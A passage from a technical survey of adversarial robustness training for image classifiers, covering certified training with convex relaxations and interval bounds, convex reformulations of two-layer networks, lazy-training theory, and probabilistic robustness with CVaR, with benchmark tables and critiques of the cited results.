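The right-hand side is linear in x, so its minimum is at an end of the interval. The bound is −0.5 with α = 0, −2.5 with α = 1, and 1/6 with α = 1/3. All three are valid, but only the last proves that the prediction is safe. Wong and Kolter set α to u/(u − ℓ), where [ℓ, u] is the unit's input range, rather than searching for the best value. For the second unit, this happens to be 1/3.

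This choice makes the calculation linear, so one backward pass through a slightly modified network gives the bound. The last step minimises a linear function over the norm ball, and the dual norm gives the minimum, as it does for a linear classifier. Most of the computation goes into finding ℓ and u for every unit, which the algorithm does layer by layer, with an extra pass for each input coordinate and each unstable unit. Training a small MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics processor, 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

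The procedure gives a lower bound on the correct label's lead over each wrong label. Inserting these bounds into the cross-entropy loss gives an upper bound on the robust loss, which training lowers by gradient descent. Tied perturbations no longer cause difficulty, because the update doesn't hold a separate perturbation fixed. Where the bound is differentiable, a short enough step against its gradient lowers it. But the bound, like the ordinary loss of a network, isn't convex in the parameters, so training may still end at a poor local minimum. Of the four guarantees, the relaxation replaces inner exactness with an upper bound and doesn't provide outer convexity.

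Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the answer. It is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, while adversarial accuracy is an upper bound. Wong and Kolter's results, converted from errors to accuracies, show how far apart the two bounds can be.

| Data set and radius | Training | Unaltered | PGD | Certified |
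|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 98.93% | 18.32% | 0% |
| | On the bound | 98.20% | 95.89% | 94.18% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), 0.1 | Ordinary | 90.64% | 18.15% | 0% |
| | On the bound | 78.27% | 68.37% | 65.47% |
| Human activity from phone sensors, 0.05 | Ordinary | 95.05% | 36.18% | 18.44% |
| | On the bound | 92.20% | 78.48% | 78.10% |

For the MNIST network trained on the bound, the true worst-case accuracy on the test set lies between 94.18% and 95.89%. The same method cannot certify any images for the ordinary network, although PGD fails to find an adversarial example for 18% of them. Training on the bound therefore makes the network more robust and makes its robustness easier to prove.

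The same calculation can screen inputs after training, when the correct label is unknown. If the bound proves that the predicted label is constant throughout the ball around an input, the input cannot be an adversarial copy of an image that the network would have classified correctly. The test flags every adversarial example within the radius, but also some harmless inputs.

### The cost in accuracy

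A network that is easy to certify may be less accurate than one trained against PGD. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design against PGD and with four relaxation methods, including Wong and Kolter's, then tested them all with an extensive version of AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the best relaxation method was up to 25 percentage points less accurate than adversarial training on unaltered images and up to 15 points less accurate under attack. On Tiny ImageNet, the gaps reached 35 and 20 points.

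There were exceptions under ℓ∞ attacks. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a fast version of interval training (a looser relaxation, explained below) reached 94.2% accuracy under attack, compared with 90.5% for adversarial training and 77.6% for Wong and Kolter's method. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it reached 32.5% under attack, compared with 30.2% for adversarial training, but its accuracy on unaltered images was only about 46%, versus 76%.

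In another experiment, De Bartolomeis and colleagues limited the attacker to random perpendicular directions, where a search along each line finds the worst perturbation. Both adversarial training and the final test could use this perturbation, so a weak inner search could not distort the comparison. The relaxation was still less accurate on CIFAR-10, by up to 15 points on unaltered images and 5 points under attack. This is good evidence that the loss comes from the relaxation itself.

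De Bartolomeis and colleagues explain the gap in accuracy mainly by unstable units, where the triangle relaxation is looser than the ReLU. If the overestimated set of outputs crosses the best decision boundary, training penalises errors that no real perturbation can cause. Larger perturbations, smaller distances between classes, and attack directions that point more directly towards the boundary all increased both the number of unstable units and the gap. These are correlations, and they acknowledge that one cannot change the number of unstable units while keeping everything else fixed.

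### Interval bounds and current certified training

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is looser than the triangle relaxation but much cheaper. It gives every unit a range and ignores how the units depend on one another. If a layer's inputs have centres μ and radii r, a linear layer with weights W and offsets b produces ranges with

centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with 0. In the earlier example, the two units have outputs in [0, 2] and [0, 1], so the final score lies in [−0.5, 3.5]. IBP therefore cannot prove that the input is safe, although the triangle relaxation can.

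Networks trained with these loose intervals often have higher certified accuracy than networks trained with tighter relaxations, which researchers call the paradox of certified training. De Bartolomeis and colleagues recount one explanation, that tighter relaxations can make the training loss less smooth. Training needs a bound that is easy to minimise as well as tight. The paradox did not hold in all of their experiments, where Wong and Kolter's tighter relaxation was the best certified method on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 attacks and under ℓ∞ attacks at 2/255.

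According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), IBP is at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods for certified training. Many of these methods combine it with ordinary attacks. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), for example, Alessandro De Palma and colleagues trained networks using weighted averages of the interval bound and the loss under attack, then certified them with a slower, more precise verifier. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they reported about 35% certified accuracy and 53% accuracy on unaltered images.

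The best network on RobustBench, which is far larger and had far more training data, has an adversarial accuracy of 73.71% at that radius. The gap is a rough measure of how much accuracy one currently gives up for a proof. Certified training still borrows from adversarial training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) uses networks that withstand attacks in practice to help train certified ones. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) draws on methods for tuning several objectives at once, which suits certified training because certified and ordinary accuracy conflict.

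The range of usable architectures has also been narrow. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) notes that only recent methods can handle nonlinear activations other than ReLU. Even a perfect certificate covers only the chosen perturbation set. Wong and Kolter cite specially made glasses that fooled a face-recognition system, a change that lies outside any small ℓ∞ ball.

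### Activation patterns make training convex

In the two-weight network a·b·x, replacing the product ab with a single variable v makes the loss (ab − 1)² convex, and any v can be split into two factors afterwards. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen, 2020) extended this idea to two-layer ReLU networks, which have one hidden layer and an output layer.

Such a network computes Σⱼ αⱼ ReLU(uⱼ·x), where uⱼ holds the input weights of unit j and αⱼ is its output weight. A unit's activation pattern records which of the n training examples have uⱼ·x ≥ 0. If the pattern is fixed, the unit outputs uⱼ·x for those examples and 0 for the rest, so its outputs on the training data are linear in uⱼ.

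The convex program includes every possible pattern. For pattern i, let dᵢₖ be 1 if the pattern includes example k and 0 otherwise. Let vᵢ stand for the product of input and output weights when the output weight is positive, and let wᵢ do the same, with the sign reversed, when it is negative. The network's output on example xₖ is then

Σᵢ dᵢₖ xₖ·(vᵢ − wᵢ).

This is linear in the unknowns, so any convex loss of the output is also convex in them. Linear constraints ensure that each vᵢ and wᵢ has pattern i. The usual penalty on squared weights becomes a penalty on the lengths ‖vᵢ‖₂ and ‖wᵢ‖₂, which is also convex. Pilanci and Ergen proved that the convex program has the same minimum as the original problem if the hidden layer is wide enough, and that n + 1 units always suffice.

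### Adding robust constraints

A perturbation can switch a unit on or off, after which the program no longer describes the network correctly. Bai, Gautam and colleagues, in *Practical Convex Formulations of One-hidden-layer Neural Network Adversarial Training*, prevent this with stronger constraints. For an ℓ∞ ball, they require

xₖ·vᵢ ≥ ε‖vᵢ‖₁ if dᵢₖ = 1, and xₖ·vᵢ ≤ −ε‖vᵢ‖₁ if dᵢₖ = 0,

and the same for wᵢ. By the dual-norm argument, no allowed perturbation can then switch a unit on or off for any training example. In the language of relaxations, every unit is stable.

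Inside each ball the network is now linear, with weights sₖ = Σᵢ dᵢₖ(vᵢ − wᵢ). With labels of ±1 and the hinge loss, the robust loss on example k is

max(0, 1 − yₖ sₖ·xₖ + ε‖sₖ‖₁).

This is the closed form for a linear classifier, except that each example has its own weights. It solves the inner maximisation exactly and is convex in the unknowns, so the outer minimisation is convex and has a usable subgradient.

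The program excludes every network with a unit that is unstable on the training data, including networks that might be more robust. Its minimum is therefore only an upper bound on the lowest achievable robust objective. The restriction can force all the weights to zero. This happens if the units have no bias terms and one training image xₖ has all its pixel values below ε, because |xₖ·vᵢ| is then smaller than ε‖vᵢ‖₁ for every nonzero vᵢ.

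### Why the exact program grows so fast

Each training example xₖ defines a plane through the origin, u·xₖ = 0, in the space of input weights u. These planes divide the space into regions, and each region corresponds to one activation pattern. For n training examples whose data matrix has rank r, which usually equals the number of input features, there are at most 2r(e(n − 1)/r)^r patterns, where e ≈ 2.718. For the full CIFAR-10 training set, this bound is about 10⁵⁰⁶⁰.

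*Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks* (Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) gives the running time of a standard interior-point method on the exact program as proportional to d³r³(n/r)^(3r), where n is the number of examples, d is the number of inputs and r is the rank of the data matrix. With ten inputs and a full-rank data matrix, doubling the number of examples multiplies this by 2³⁰, or about a billion. The robust program may need even more activation patterns, because it has to include those of all the perturbed data sets.

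The practical version samples a manageable number of patterns, P_s, by drawing random weight vectors and recording their patterns. For given ψ and ξ between 0 and 1, Bai and colleagues prove a guarantee if P_s is at least the smaller of

(n + 1)/(ψξ) − 1 and (2/ξ)(n + 1 − ln ψ).

With probability at least 1 − ξ over the choice of sample, adding one more random pattern then lowers the training loss with probability at most ψ. The number of patterns needed grows only linearly with the number of training examples n. It is about 12,000 for n = 600 and ψ = ξ = 0.1.

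This guarantee limits how often another pattern would lower the loss but not by how much, so a rare pattern could still lower it considerably. Bai and colleagues suggest applying the result repeatedly, but with ψ = 0.1 the combined probability bound reaches 1 and becomes uninformative after ten more patterns, while the exact program may have vastly more. They acknowledge that the theorem does not directly bound the gap between the sampled and exact programs.

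They tested the approximation on 40 random points in the plane, where the loss hardly improved beyond 128 patterns. They compared this with an upper bound of 11,239 possible patterns. But 40 lines through the origin divide a plane into at most 80 regions, so there are at most 80 patterns, or 1,562 with bias terms. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about problems with hundreds of inputs.

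### Experiments with convex adversarial training

The main robust experiment used 600 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, reduced to 147 input values each, with ε = 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. Bai and colleagues sampled 36 patterns, far fewer than the theorem requires, which gave networks with at most 72 hidden units. They compared the results with gradient training of 72-unit networks, averaged over seven runs.

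| Training method | Unaltered | PGD | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, gradient descent | 79.56% | 45.60% | 0.315 |
| Ordinary, convex program | 81.01% | 0.36% | 0.007 |
| Adversarial, gradient descent with PGD | 76.56% | 62.44% | 0.822 |
| Adversarial, convex program | 78.36% | 66.81% | 0.651 |

The two adversarial rows show that the convex program reached a lower objective than PGD training, even though it minimises an upper bound. So a network of the same size with a lower robust objective existed, and gradient descent did not find it. This is direct evidence that the non-convexity of the outer problem can matter, at least for small networks.

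For ordinary training, however, optimising more thoroughly removed almost all resistance to attack. The convex program lowered the training objective from 0.315 to 0.007 and slightly raised accuracy on unaltered images, but accuracy under PGD fell from 45.60% to 0.36%.

Bai and colleagues also trained networks on this subset with Wong and Kolter's relaxation, which reached 58.65% under PGD. Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues' 2018 relaxation, based on semidefinite programming, reached 40.45%. These methods leave the outer problem non-convex, and their bounds can be loose, but they also apply to test images. The convex program's exact worst case holds only around the training images, because its constraints do not keep units stable elsewhere.

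A lower objective does not ensure better predictions either. On the digits 2 and 8 from MNIST, with squared error and no attack, a general-purpose solver for the convex program reached a training loss of 1.1 but a test accuracy of only 71.0%. Gradient descent stopped at a loss of 422 and scored 98.9%. Bai and colleagues' faster algorithm for the same program also scored 98.9% when they stopped it early, at a loss of 223. It took 13 minutes, compared with about four hours for the general-purpose solver and just over one minute for gradient descent.

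Bai and colleagues argue that their robust analysis extends to deeper networks, some convolutional networks and networks with several outputs, for which other researchers have found convex programs. But their theorems and experiments on adversarial training cover only networks with one hidden layer and a single output, which are much simpler than the networks that lead RobustBench.

### Why very wide networks are almost convex

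Bai and colleagues also describe a simpler method for ordinary training, which draws the hidden weights at random and trains only the output weights. Training is convex because the network's output is linear in the output weights. For the same reason, the network's robust loss would be convex in those weights, although finding the worst perturbation would be as hard as before.

Something similar happens when one trains all the weights of a very wide network. Suppose m copies of the two-weight network share the work, with output

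f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼbⱼx.

Suppose every weight starts at +1 or −1, x = 1, and each weight moves by at most R/√m. The terms linear in these movements can change the output by up to 2R, and the products of two movements can change it by at most R²/√m. With R = 1 and m = 10,000, these limits are 2 and 0.01. So the output of a wide network can change substantially while each weight hardly moves, and over such short distances the output is almost linear in the weights.

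*Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), by Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler, developed the general theory of what researchers call lazy training, in which the weights θ stay so close to their initial values that the network's output is almost linear in them. A convex loss of a linear function is convex, so the loss is almost convex in θ for every fixed perturbation δ, and the robust loss is almost convex as well. The attacker's problem gets no easier, because the output is still a complicated function of the input.

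### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Ruiqi Gao and colleagues applied this theory to adversarial training in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019). The core argument is short if we assume exact convexity. Let θₜ be the parameters at step t, δₜ the perturbation that the attack finds at that step, and θ* the parameters with the lowest robust loss. Gradient steps on a sequence of convex losses do almost as well, on average, as any fixed choice of parameters, so the average of L(θₜ, δₜ) is at most the average of L(θ*, δₜ) plus an error that shrinks with more steps. Since no attack can raise the loss of θ* above its robust loss, training brings the average loss on the perturbations it encounters down to about the lowest achievable robust loss.

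This argument works for any attack, however bad, which is also its weakness. It would hold even for an attack that always returned δ = 0, which would reduce adversarial training to ordinary training. The theorem solves the outer problem but doesn't show how far the training attack falls short of the worst case.

Gao and colleagues also proved that wide enough networks near initialisation can reach near-zero robust training loss, but their proof requires a width exponential in the number of inputs and an unusual activation function. Yi Zhang, Orestis Plevrakis and colleagues removed both requirements in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020). They proved that ReLU networks converge to a low robust training loss on well-separated training examples, with a width that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

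### Robustness against staying near the start

Yunjuan Wang, Enayat Ullah and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) that two-layer networks whose weights stay close to their random initial values remain vulnerable to attacks that take a single gradient step, even if the networks generalise well to unaltered inputs.

A rough calculation suggests that small adversarial perturbations can greatly change a ReLU network's output even at initialisation. Suppose the network is (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x), with aⱼ = ±1, standard Gaussian weights wⱼ and a d-dimensional input x of length 1. Its initial output is typically around 0.7 in size, but its gradient with respect to the input has length about √(d/2). For d = 784 this is almost 20, so an attacker can shift the output by 1 with a perturbation of length about 0.05, if the slope stays roughly constant. A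 random perturbation of the same length typically shifts the output by only about 0.04.

Training has to remove this steep random slope to make the network robust. If each wⱼ moves by at most R/√m, the slope changes by an amount of order R, so R must be comparable to √d. Wang and colleagues keep R fixed as the number of inputs grows, and then most of the initial slope remains. Their theorem is compatible with the convergence results because a proof can allow a larger R if the network is wide enough. In the linear example, the non-linear remainder is R²/√m, so keeping it equally small with R near √d requires a width proportional to d². (Pairing units so that they cancel at the start removes the initial slope, and this calculation no longer applies.)

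Practical networks seem to become robust by leaving the lazy regime early in training. In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (2022), Noel Loo and colleagues measured the linear approximation of a network around its current weights as training progressed. Adversarial training soon produced a different approximation from ordinary training, and it gave some robustness even when the rest of the training used only unaltered images. When they then held this approximation fixed, further adversarial training reached up to 76.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at ε = 4/255. Nearly convex training can therefore produce a robust classifier, but in these experiments it started from features that non-convex training had already learned.

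## Training against most perturbations instead of all

Certified training and the convex reformulations aim to protect each image against every perturbation in the ball. If the disturbance is random instead of deliberate, one can require only that most perturbations leave the prediction correct. This weaker requirement might reduce accuracy less, and it does not involve searching for the worst case.

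### Probabilistic robustness

The probabilistic robustness of a classifier at an input x is the probability that it classifies x + δ correctly, where δ is drawn from a fixed distribution on the perturbation set, such as the uniform distribution on an ℓ∞ ball. Stefan Webb and colleagues proposed this measure for neural networks in 2018. The idea resembles chance-constrained optimisation, which dates from the 1950s and requires a constraint to hold with high probability instead of always.

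Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, turned this measure into a training objective. They fix a tolerance ρ, such as 0.01, and count an input as a failure only if more than a fraction ρ of the perturbations cause an error. For a general loss, they replace the maximum over the ball with a quantile, the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ:

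min over θ of E[ quantile_ρ over random δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

At ρ = 0 this is the worst case, apart from perturbations with probability zero. Robey and colleagues argue that adversarial training is too conservative because it gives rare perturbations as much influence as common ones.

They also claim that ρ = ½ gives the average loss if the noise is symmetric. This is not true in general, because the distribution of the loss can be skewed even when the noise is symmetric. If the loss is δ² and δ is uniform between −1 and 1, the median loss is 1/4 but the mean is 1/3.

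### Replacing the quantile with CVaR

Training against most perturbations instead of all can make the outer minimisation non-convex, because the maximum of several convex losses is convex but a quantile of them may not be. Suppose three equally likely perturbations have losses 0, 1 + θ and 1 − θ, with θ between −1 and 1. Setting ρ = 1/3 excludes the largest loss, so the quantile is the second largest, 1 − |θ|. This function has a peak at θ = 0 and minima at θ = −1 and θ = 1, although each loss is linear in θ.

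Robey and colleagues instead minimise CVaR, the mean of the worst fraction ρ of the losses. CVaR is never below the quantile, and it is convex in θ whenever the loss is convex in θ for each perturbation. However, minimising CVaR can give a different θ from minimising the quantile. In the example, the worst third is a single perturbation, so CVaR equals the maximum loss, 1 + |θ|. This is lowest at θ = 0, where the quantile is highest.

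CVaR has a convenient formula:

CVaR = min over u of { u + E[ max(0, L − u) ] / ρ }.

Raising the cutoff u slightly increases the first term and reduces the second by P(L > u)/ρ times as much. These changes cancel when the loss exceeds u with probability ρ, so the best cutoff is the (1 − ρ)-quantile of the loss. The training algorithm estimates this quantile by sampling.

1. For each image in the batch, draw M random perturbations and compute their losses.
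2. Lower the image's cutoff u slightly if fewer than a fraction ρ of the losses reach it, and raise it if more do.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 a fixed number of times, with new draws.
4. Update θ with a gradient step that lowers the average of max(0, L − u)/ρ, so that only perturbations with losses above the cutoff contribute.

The search for u is a convex problem in one variable for any network. It replaces the non-concave maximisation in adversarial training, but the algorithm must estimate an expectation from a few samples. The outer problem is still non-convex for a network.

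### What random draws can find

Robey and colleagues drew 20 perturbations at a time. If the perturbations that fool the network fill one millionth of the ball, the probability that 20 draws include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)²⁰ ≈ 0.00002.

If training made one such set of draws in each of 100 passes through the data, it would still find a failure for only about one image in 500.

Twenty draws are also too few to represent a small tolerance. For any ρ up to 1/20, the CVaR of a single set of 20 losses is the largest of them, so tolerances of 0.01 and 0.0001 give the same value. For the earlier linear classifier with 10,000 equal-sized weights, the largest harmful shift in 20 uniform draws from the ball is typically about 0.011, while the worst case is 1.0.

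With a tolerance of 0.01, the method is meant to ignore failures that fill only a millionth of the ball, but an attacker can still find them. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, Robey and colleagues' CVaR-trained network classified 93.82% of unaltered images correctly, but only 0.71% under a PGD attack. A PGD-trained network classified 84.38% of unaltered images correctly and 47.07% under attack.

They also measured the share of test images classified correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations. CVaR training reached 88.55%, PGD training 82.32%, and the best baseline, DALE, 82.90%. The lead over DALE is 5.65 points, slightly less than the "more than six" they claim. On MNIST, CVaR training led PGD training by only 0.2 points.

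This measurement is noisy because it uses 100 draws per image. An image whose true failure probability is 2% should not pass the 99% test, but there is a 40% chance that at most one of its 100 draws fails and it passes.

### Does the trade-off with accuracy disappear?

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Robey and colleagues argue that probabilistic robustness largely avoids this drop, and they prove a version of the claim for linear classifiers. They assume two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and unit variance in every direction, and perturbations drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball with radius ε smaller than ‖μ‖.

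If a linear classifier's decision boundary passes through the ball of radius ε around x, it cuts off a cap, and the perturbations in that cap cause errors. Let v be the distance from the centre of the ball to a cap that holds a fraction ρ of the ball's volume. An input then fails the probabilistic test exactly when it lies within v of the boundary or on the wrong side. For such a classifier, tolerating a fraction ρ of errors is therefore equivalent to requiring robustness to a worst-case attack of radius v instead of ε.

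In high dimensions, v is small because most of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, v is about 0.042ε at ρ = 0.01 and still only about 0.086ε at ρ = one in a million. Robey and colleagues prove that, for any fixed ρ above zero, the gap between the best linear classifier's probabilistic error and the lowest possible ordinary error shrinks like 1/√d, whereas at ρ = 0 the gap does not shrink.

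For example, when ‖μ‖ = 2, ε = 1 and the classes are equally common, the lowest ordinary error is 2.3%, the lowest probabilistic error at ρ = 0.01 is 2.5%, and the lowest worst-case error is 15.9%. The same classifier, which predicts the sign of μ·x, achieves all three. The errors differ only because the tests differ in severity, so even optimising for worst-case robustness doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy here.

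Worst-case robustness trades off against accuracy when one class is rarer. If only a tenth of the examples belong to class +1, the classifier with the lowest worst-case error moves its boundary towards that class, and its error on unaltered inputs rises from 1.2% to 1.9%. The probabilistic classifier's error stays at 1.2%. The theorem therefore supports the claim that probabilistic robustness reduces accuracy very little, but this is because the requirement becomes very weak in high dimensions.

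### How many examples are needed

Robey and colleagues also compare sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to come close to the best classifier in a class. For any small ρ₀, they construct a class of classifiers for which worst-case learning needs a number of examples proportional to log₂(1/ρ₀). Ordinary learning needs only a constant number for this class, and so does probabilistic learning with any tolerance between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀. The gap grows without limit as ρ₀ shrinks, but slowly, since the logarithm is only about 20 when ρ₀ is one in a million. The class also has to change with ρ₀, so the result shows that such problems exist but does not establish an advantage for neural networks.

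Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023) show in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* that probabilistic robustness can also be impossible to learn. They measure the complexity of a class of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. If this number is finite, a learner with enough data can succeed at ordinary learning by choosing the member with the fewest training errors. Omar Montasser and colleagues showed in 2019 that learning can fail for worst-case robustness even when the VC dimension is finite, if the learner has to choose a member of the class, as it does when training a network of fixed design.

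Raman and colleagues prove the same for the probabilistic test at every tolerance below 1, even with uniform noise on ordinary norm balls and a VC dimension of at most 1. In their construction, every classifier errs on exactly a fraction ρ of each of several separate balls, which is the most the test allows. Each classifier also errs on a tiny extra region in some of the balls, so it fails the test on those balls. For every selection of balls, some classifier fails on exactly that selection. A learner trained on examples from only some of the balls cannot determine which classifiers pass on the others. For any number of examples, there is a problem of this kind on which some classifier is perfectly robust but, with probability at least 1/7, the learner chooses one that fails on more than an eighth of inputs.

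The construction depends on the sharp threshold, since a tiny additional region changes the loss from 0 to 1. Raman and colleagues show that learning succeeds for every class with finite VC dimension if the loss changes gradually with P, the fraction of perturbations that cause an error, as in min(P/ρ, 1). Learning also succeeds with the sharp threshold if the learner trains at a stricter tolerance ρ* and its loss at ρ only has to match the lowest achievable loss at ρ*. The number of examples sufficient for learning then grows roughly as the VC dimension divided by (ρ − ρ*)².

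They also prove that minimising the *worst-case* error on the training data gives probabilistic robustness on new data. The argument uses three losses:

probabilistic failure (0 or 1) ≤ min(P/ρ, 1) ≤ worst-case failure (0 or 1).

A low worst-case error on the training set keeps the middle loss low there. With enough examples, the middle loss is also low on new data, and this limits the probabilistic error. This works for any noise distribution on the perturbation set, and the learner does not need to know which one. However, the learner has to find the exact minimum of the worst-case training error, and the guarantee is only as good as the lowest worst-case error in the class. Reducing ρ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of examples that suffices by at least 100.

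### A direct comparison of training methods

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models, 7 data sets and 10 architectures. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training used no perturbations, and the other methods used perturbations of at most 8/255 (about 0.03) in the ℓ∞ norm. The probabilistic test used uniform noise with a larger radius of 0.12.

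| Training method | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Probabilistic robustness | Generalisation gap | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 47.07% | 2.54 | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 70.48% | 2.31 | 3 |
| CVaR, 20 draws | 89.91% | 0.0% | 68.27% | 2.72 | 61 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.83% | 46.34% | 94.85% | 12.03 | 30 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 44.77% | 94.72% | 8.15 | 27 |
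| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 95.46% | 12.57 | 160 |

The generalisation gap is the drop in probabilistic robustness from training images to test images, in percentage points. An epoch is one pass through the training data. KL-PGD searches for perturbations that change the network's output probabilities as much as possible, then trains on them with the usual cross-entropy loss.

PGD training appears far ahead on probabilistic robustness, although it optimises for the worst case. CVaR training takes twice as long as PGD training, even though Robey and colleagues presented it as needing considerably less computation. The CVaR network also shows a familiar sign of gradient masking. It classified 33.45% of images correctly under 20-step PGD, but 0.0% under a 20-step attack that maximises differences between class scores.

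The column for probabilistic robustness covers only images that the network classifies correctly before any perturbation, so a classifier that gives every image the same label would score 100%. Zhang and colleagues exclude the other images because a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer is not robust in any useful sense. A measure can include all images without crediting such wrong answers. Robey and colleagues compare each prediction with the true label, so an image that the network gets wrong throughout the ball counts as a failure.

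Multiplying the restricted measure by accuracy on unaltered images gives the probability that a network classifies a random test image correctly both before and after the perturbation. Using this probability instead changes the ranking considerably.

| Training method | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
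| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| CVaR | 88.7% | 78.9% | 61.4% |
| PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |

At the training radius, training on either kind of noise beats PGD training by more than nine points. At a radius of 0.12, PGD training is well ahead of training on uniform noise but level with training on Gaussian noise. When the test noise at this radius is also Gaussian, PGD training leads by about 11 points.

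CVaR does worse than plain uniform noise at every radius in this comparison, but Robey and colleagues found the opposite. They measured the share of all images that a model still classifies correctly under 99% of perturbations within 8/255, and reported 88.55% for CVaR, 79.19% for noise training and 82.32% for PGD. Converting PRBench's results to the same measure gives 83.2% for CVaR, 89.4% for noise training and 82.2% for PGD. The PGD results are nearly the same, but the order of CVaR and noise training is reversed, so the benefit of focusing on the worst random draws seems to depend on the details of training.

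The generalisation gaps also need careful interpretation. At radius 0.12 the PGD network scores 94.85% on test images, so a gap of 12.03 points would put its score on training images above 100%. The gaps must therefore come from a different measure, most likely one that includes misclassified images. If so, they partly reflect the ordinary difference in accuracy between training and test images.

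CVaR training has a smaller gap in experiments. Zhang and colleagues explain this by stating that the CVaR objective is smooth whenever the underlying loss is, but that is not true in general. For the loss 1 + θδ, with δ uniform between −1 and 1, the gradient in θ is constant for each δ, but CVaR equals 1 + (1 − ρ)|θ|, which has a kink at θ = 0. Their proposition therefore does not explain the smaller gap.

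### Is separate probabilistic training necessary?

Based on these experiments, Zhang and colleagues cautiously propose the "bold hypothesis" that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve probabilistic robustness, because strong adversarial training already improves it. The theorem of Raman and colleagues about minimising worst-case error also supports this hypothesis, as does the finding that the PGD network did best on the restricted measure under uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise.

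The hypothesis is convincing for a system that faces both attackers and noise, but less convincing for one that faces only noise. Training on one random perturbation per image takes a tenth of the time of PGD training and keeps about ten more percentage points of ordinary accuracy. The case for PGD is weaker still for a large pre-trained vision transformer. At radius 0.12, the transformer correctly classifies 89.1% of all CIFAR-10 images both before and after the perturbation with uniform-noise training, compared with 86.7% with ordinary training and 85.6% with PGD training.

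AT-PR, a method that several of the same researchers published in 2025, combines the two aims. It runs PGD from several starting points, five in this benchmark, and explores the area around each adversarial example it finds. It then trains on the example with the largest surrounding region in which every point causes an error. Removing a large region of errors should raise probabilistic robustness more than removing an isolated point.

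In the ResNet-18 comparison, AT-PR had higher accuracy on unaltered images than PGD training and slightly higher probabilistic robustness, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.3 points lower. KL-PGD was more accurate than AT-PR both on unaltered images and under AutoAttack, came within a point of its probabilistic robustness, and took a sixth of the time. The choice of loss for the attack may therefore matter more than the search for wide regions of errors.

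### An adversarial method with an average-case objective

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, preprint, September 2026) offers a theoretical link between adversarial training and probabilistic robustness. It defines two distributions over images. The distance distribution p is a Gaussian centred on the original image, with density proportional to exp(−c₁‖δ‖²) for a perturbation δ, restricted to valid brightness values. The victim distribution q gives more probability to images with a higher loss f, with density exp(c₂f)/Z, where Z makes the total probability 1. Multiplying the two densities and rescaling produces an adversarial distribution, which concentrates on images that are both close to the original and likely to fool the network.

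The main theorem gives a lower bound on probabilistic robustness under noise from p:

PR ≥ 1 − [ log Z − H(p) − KL(p‖q) ] / γ*.

Here H(p) is the entropy of p, and γ* is c₂ times the lowest loss of any misclassified image. The authors interpret the bound as a reason to push p and q apart, so that few images are both close to the original and misclassified. Expanding the divergence gives

KL(p‖q) = −H(p) − c₂E_p[f] + log Z.

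After substitution, both the entropy and log Z cancel, which leaves

PR ≥ 1 − c₂E_p[f] / γ*.

The constant c₂ also cancels, because γ* contains it. This leaves Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with mean m has probability at most m/k of reaching a level k. The opening discussion of noise training used the same argument with k = 0.69, the lowest loss a misclassified image can have.

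Maximising the bound for fixed γ* therefore means minimising the expected loss under Gaussian noise, which is average-case training. Zhang and colleagues derive this identity in an appendix, but describe the objective as a scaled form of adversarial training because they estimate it from adversarial samples. They draw images from the adversarial distribution and weight each one in proportion to exp(−c₂f), which exactly cancels the extra probability that distribution gives to high losses. Suppose two perturbations are equally likely under noise, with losses 0 and 2, and c₂ = 1. Sampling from the adversarial distribution gives the second one 88% of the time, but the weights make both count equally, so the estimated mean loss is 1. Drawing directly from the Gaussian would estimate the same mean without an attack.

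### How the algorithm differs from the theory

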